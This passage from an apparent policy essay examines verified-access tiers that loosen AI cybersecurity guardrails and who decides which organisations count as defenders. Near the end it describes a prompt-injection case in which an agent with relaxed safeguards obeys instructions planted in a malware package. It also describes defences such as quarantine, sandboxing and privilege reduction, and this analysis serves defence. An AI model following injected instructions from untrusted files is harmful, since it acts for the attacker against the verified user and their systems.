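The companies have a case for favouring applicants with an employer or published research. An unknown applicant who wants to write exploits may be a talented beginner or a criminal, and the application looks the same either way. Years of public research are hard to fake. Individuals without a reputation can still apply to Defense Access, which asks them for an identity document and a description of their work.

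A researcher with a long public record but no company still can't apply for Red Team Access. This is hard to justify, because a year-old firm with two certified testers can apply even though the researcher can offer better evidence. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteers secure open-source software. The credits make the models cheaper for these projects but don't loosen the guardrails for individuals.

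### Who decides who counts as a defender

According to Anthropic's earlier October description, the company may turn down an organisation whose main business is not defensive work or whose activities it cannot confirm. It also considers whether a government could force the organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Each reason is sensible, but together they mean that a private company is judging other countries' legal systems.

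OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security "ecosystem", a criterion that probably helps large vendors. Axios called OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity's "kingmakers" in a headline. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

Helton's comparison with banks fails here because US law made banks liable for what criminals did with their money, and so gave them a legal duty to know their customers, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly write their own rules. Their advantage is that they can see how people use the models and can withdraw access quickly. A public licensing office would be slower, and it would still have to decide who counts as a defender.

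US policy mostly leaves the choice to the companies. The executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), explicitly creates no mandatory licensing. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates after classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and the developer and the government then choose those partners together.

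The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including these models where appropriate. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are among the defenders least likely to have a testing team or a public record. It relies on criminal law to address misuse, and directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

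The export controls came ten days later and were mandatory. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, so for a time officials decided which defenders could use the model. They still have a role in Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier, because the company reviews every application with the US government. A power company in another country that wants this level of access to test its own grid therefore depends partly on US officials.

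### A verified user and an unverified file

Anthropic and OpenAI verify the person who sends a request, but that person's agent still reads text written by unverified people. Suppose the analyst with the suspect software package now has Defense Access, so the agent refuses less often and gets further into the code. If the agent follows an instruction injected into the package, the provider sees another request from a verified account and applies the same relaxed guardrails, even though the instruction came from the package's author.

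Verified access raises an account's privileges regardless of whose text the agent reads. This conflicts with David C's recommendation that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The conflict is more dangerous with Daybreak Red, because a model that completes 95% of advanced attack requests will rarely refuse an attacker's instructions when the agent is hijacked.

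Anthropic's programme also changes only the security guardrails. A comment about weapons, like the one in the Hades packages, could therefore still trigger a different guardrail and leave a verified malware analyst without a verdict.

OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to take three precautions that do not depend on who the user is: running the models in isolated environments without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet, reviewing the agent's actions before they take effect, and enforcing the list of authorised systems through permissions.

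Teams can also limit where the looser guardrails apply. OpenAI leaves them off until an administrator enables them, and users of its Codex app then turn them on for individual requests. Anthropic lets organisations assign them to particular workspaces or roles, and advises treating them like any other privileged access.

Verified access fits well with a quarantine design. The agent that reads the malware needs verified access because it handles the material that triggers refusals, but it doesn't need tools that reach the company's systems. The agent that acts on the findings needs those tools but never reads the malware, so it can often keep the ordinary guardrails.

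A penetration tester can't divide the work as easily, because the same agent has to read a hostile server's replies, choose the next attack and carry it out, all with relaxed safeguards. The tester still has to rely on a sandbox and a firewall to limit the damage.
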